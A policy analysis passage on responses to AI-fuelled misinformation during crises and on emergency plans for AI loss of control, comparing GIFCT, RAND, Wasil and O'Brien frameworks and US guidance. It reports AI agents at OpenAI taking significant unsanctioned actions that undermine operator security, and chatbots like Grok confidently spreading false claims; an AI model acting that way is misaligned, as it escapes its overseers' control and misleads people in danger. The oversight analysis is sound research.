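Rumours about an attacker are harder to handle than his video, because moderators cannot tell whether a rumour is true by looking at it. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, on 29 July 2024, a website called Channel3Now published a false name for him. Rioters attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the lack of facts about the suspect had "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow" (quoted in Stockwell, *Riot Starter*, 2026).

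The police had almost no verification delay, since they had the suspect in custody. But English law and practice restrict what they can publish about a suspect, especially one under 18. The police said the next day that the name was wrong. A judge let the media publish the correct name on 1 August, after the riots had begun.

Ten months later, a man drove into a crowd at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade. The same police force announced within about two hours that he was white, British and local, and no riots followed. The quick announcement probably helped, but the two cases are not directly comparable, because the driver's identity removed the pretext for anti-immigrant riots and nobody had died.

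*Adding Fuel to the Fire*, by Stockwell and two other researchers, counts at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI helped to spread falsehoods. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for AI research, published the study in February 2026. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated security incident, according to Horton (2026) in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*. Neither Horton nor Stockwell explains how the researchers chose the cases or says how many crises they ruled out. The 15 are therefore best read as a minimum, and they cannot show how often a crisis involves AI-made falsehoods. Stockwell describes the following five.

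| Event | What AI did | Harm that Stockwell describes |
|---|---|---|
| Southport murders, July 2024 | ran the news site behind the false name, at least in part; produced songs and pictures inciting violence | riots and injuries, with several causes |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan, 2025 | Grok took old film of an airport in Sudan for a strike on a Pakistani airbase | a risk of escalation |
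| Liverpool parade, May 2025 | fake accounts made 40% of the claims that the driver was an immigrant | confusion |
| Shooting of the US activist Charlie Kirk, September 2025 | image tools changed the suspect's face; Grok named an innocent person as the killer | shock to the person named |
| Bondi Beach attack, Australia, December 2025 | a faked picture seemed to show a survivor staging his injuries | over 10 million views for an antisemitic conspiracy theory |

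Southport is the only one of the five cases in which Stockwell connects the falsehoods to serious violence, and even there AI's contribution is hard to isolate. Regent (2026), in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit*, quotes the study's view that the site that published the false name existed to make money and had little human editing. A careless person could have published the same name just as fast, but AI made such sites cheaper to run and therefore more numerous. The study provides convincing evidence that these falsehoods now accompany many crises, but much weaker evidence of how much damage they add.

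The researchers want the British government to adopt a response protocol for such cases, with indicators for officials to monitor, severity levels that trigger escalation, and a formal way to exchange data with AI companies. Officials already have general guidance on false information, Government Communications' *RESIST 3*, which is meant to help them recognise and monitor threats earlier. Severity levels would save time only if somebody has the authority to act when an incident reaches one, and Horton does not say who would. Canada's election panel also had a threshold, but five officials had to agree and they had no time limit. The simulation examined how false information develops during an attack, so it did not test whether the proposed protocol would be quicker.

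AI might also help with the response. Stockwell cites DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues with people about conspiracy theories. In a test with 2,000 believers, it reduced their confidence in the theories by 20%, and some of the effect lasted two months. But those theories were old, and there was plenty of evidence against them. A chatbot may have no evidence to cite in the first hours after an attack.

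### When the chatbot is the source

Many people now ask chatbots whether something is true, so a chatbot's error can lead them to disregard an official warning. On 29 July 2025, Hawaiian time, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula led to tsunami warnings around the Pacific. Grok told users that alerts had been cancelled while they were still in force. The first waves reached Hawaii about six hours after the earthquake, and officials downgraded the warning there after about nine. The waves did little damage in Hawaii, but larger ones could have harmed people who believed Grok.

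Stockwell attributes this kind of mistake to the way chatbots handle events that happened after their training. The chatbot searches the web, finds rumours and old pages alongside official notices, and gives a confident answer instead of expressing uncertainty. The Turing researchers recommend prominent warnings when users ask about a crisis in progress, but a warning would leave the false answer on the screen. It would be safer for the chatbot to show the warning centre's latest notice, with its time of issue, and to treat an alert as valid until the issuing agency cancels it. An unnecessary hour on high ground is a minor inconvenience compared with the risk of drowning after returning to the beach too early. As with the trains at Lancaster, even a very small chance of danger justifies the cautious answer.

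The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025) suggests showing people typical fakes, such as exaggerated damage footage and invented official warnings, before each hurricane or wildfire season, so that some of the checking is done before an emergency. It also recommends that platforms have a crisis mode that promotes official information, and notes that the European Union can already require large platforms to adapt their recommendations in an emergency. Promoting official information helps only if officials have published some, which was the problem in Southport.

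### Proposals for severe AI failures

In these cases, the AI system spreads a falsehood and people cause harm by acting on it. Several groups have planned for failures in which the system itself is the danger, including loss of control, where an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control.

| Plan | Who detects | Who decides | What can stop | What exercises have tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
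| GIFCT protocol, for comparison | member companies and GIFCT staff | GIFCT's board, under fixed conditions | copies on members' platforms | regular exercises and three real activations by June 2022 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2023 | the AI company | the AI company, by thresholds set beforehand | some users, some features or the whole model | nothing reported |
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | company staff, government inspectors, a hotline | senior US officials | development of the dangerous model | nothing; they work through written scenarios |
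| RAND's loss-of-control plan, 2025 | AI companies and governments | not settled | the system, if it has not already gained too many resources | officials' decisions, in a separate RAND exercise |

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a plan for handling a dangerous fault in a model that the public already uses. The company prepares, monitors the model, applies a correction and then recovers. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the corrections, which include restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a feature, banning certain uses and shutting the model down completely. This range is the plan's main strength, because a company that can switch off one feature does not have to be nearly certain before it acts. The plan depends on the company running the model on computers it controls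 or can reach, so it offers little for a model that people have downloaded.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives government a larger role. It separates detection from escalation, in which an official recognises that a report is alarming and gets it to somebody senior, and it finds weaknesses in both. The US reporting rules of the time did not require a company to tell anyone if it noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test. If an employee called the government anyway, the official who answered might not know whom to alert, or a senior official might not understand why an AI system that speeds up AI research is a security matter. Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline with trained staff, regular interviews with company researchers, and inspectors who work inside the companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

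OpenAI's trouble in 2026 supports their view on escalation, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about a message board that other staff had found. A government inspector with access to both groups might have told the leaders about it, but could not have done so after seeing only formal test results.

Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt work on the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring experts together within 48 hours of a warning. That would be much too slow as the first response to agents like OpenAI's, which can take over a system within hours, so the company has to stop them itself without waiting for the government. A government order would matter more in the scenario Wasil and colleagues imagine, where the company's safety staff ask for a pause and its leaders refuse because they fear a less careful rival.

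*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These three require a judgement about what the model is trying to do, which can take days. A threshold based on logged events, such as an unexpected connection to the internet, is quicker to apply but will produce more false alarms, since a badly configured test can open the same connection.

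Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. Firewalls and similar defences are necessary but may not be enough. Gruetzemacher therefore pairs containment with resilience, which does not depend on a quick response. Resilience here means infrastructure and institutions that can withstand an AI system nobody has managed to stop.

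RAND has also tested how officials might decide. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on security, and had to recommend a response. Exercises like this can reveal disagreements over authority that would delay the response to a real crisis by hours. But participants face an acute crisis from the start, so they skip the stage when people have seen something odd but do not yet know it is an emergency, as at OpenAI in May and June. They also recommend a shutdown without anyone having to carry it out, a step that took OpenAI days.

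### What governments have adopted

In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that covers more of these steps. It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, which the administration calls "super intelligence" agents. The practices include preparing staff, protecting the monitors, shutting down undesired activity, and telling the government and affected organisations. Another is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting, which OpenAI had not fully done when it quickly restarted in July.

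The guidance also defines a control incident in usefully broad terms, as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the operator's security measures or its rules, explicit or implicit, even if nobody is hurt. This definition would probably have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, which the laws with reporting deadlines probably did not. However, "significant" is open to interpretation, and because the practice is voluntary, there is no penalty for arguing that an incident doesn't qualify.

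Responsibility is still unclear when an AI incident involves several organisations. More than 400 people attended a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents held by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists as future work how to divide responsibilities between model makers, the businesses that deploy the models and users. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found that the federal AI plan left open questions about who had the authority to act.

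*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. The listing gives officials a reason to prepare, but it does not show that anyone can switch off a particular model.

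### Censorship, disruption and unfamiliar failures

Critics of emergency powers fear that governments will use them against speech they dislike. China's rules on generative AI require services to uphold socialist values, so "AI security" there could cover political speech as well as runaway software. Democracies have a milder version of the problem, because a hash that blocks a killer's video can also block a journalist's excerpt from it, and the public cannot inspect the database of hashes.

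GIFCT's protocol has narrow conditions, and each company still applies its own rules to a match. The Buffalo activation also ended after less than 26 hours. But the scope has grown from video of killings to photographs, sound and text in 2021, and GIFCT then planned to include manifestos, branded publications and links. Each addition filled a real gap, and narrow powers usually become broad through additions like these. The European Union's crisis power over platforms has firmer limits, because it needs a recommendation from national regulators and lasts at most three months before renewal. An expiry date is a better safeguard than a promise of restraint because it takes effect even if officials would rather keep the power.

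Shutting down a system that hundreds of millions of people use also does harm, and some of it falls on people with no connection to the fault. O'Brien and colleagues discuss how a company may hesitate because of the damage to its own business and the difficulty of coordinating with others. A company that stops alone may lose customers to a rival whose model has the same fault. Smaller corrections reduce the damage to the business. If a fault affects only a feature that lets the model operate a web browser, and 2% of users rely on that feature, switching it off leaves the other 98% unaffected. Agreed thresholds would help with coordination, because competitors would have to stop under the same conditions. Neither measure helps a hospital that has built its work around the model. The hospital has to arrange another way of working before the shutdown.

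Rehearsed plans may not fit the next failure either. GIFCT's protocol was designed around live video, but at Buffalo much of the spread came through links and documents. GIFCT had held exercises since 2019 and had spotted this gap, but did not close it in time. Somani and colleagues call for containment measures that are flexible as well as rapid. Chatham House, the British policy institute, recommends "off-the-shelf" arrangements that officials draft in advance and adopt when a crisis creates the political will. It cites an amendment to the treaty on the ozone layer that was ready years early. This approach suits international agreements, which take months to conclude. For a failure that develops in hours, the parts of a plan most likely to remain useful in unexpected circumstances are current telephone numbers, a person with authority to stop the system, and a switch that somebody has recently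 tested.

### Deadlines under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI accord with the White House in September 2026. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Commitment | Possible use in an emergency |
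|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form an internal team to monitor model safety | could notice a fault sooner |
| 31 December 2026 | hire an external auditor | could check whether a shutdown works |
| 31 December 2026 | announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | could include a means of shutdown |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls | could set how quickly the controls must act |
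| 31 January 2027 | aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance | could ask about past delays |

None of the five commitments mentions emergency response, and the uses in the last column are possible but not required. A company could meet every deadline without ever holding a drill or giving anyone the authority to stop a model at night. The commitments are also voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A report that arrives a year later would be too late to help with the current incident, though it may improve the response to the next one.

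The White House's AI task force is handling emergencies separately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Its 120 days, counted from that meeting, end on 12 February 2027. Its recommendations will reportedly cover how Washington should respond to AI incidents, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026).
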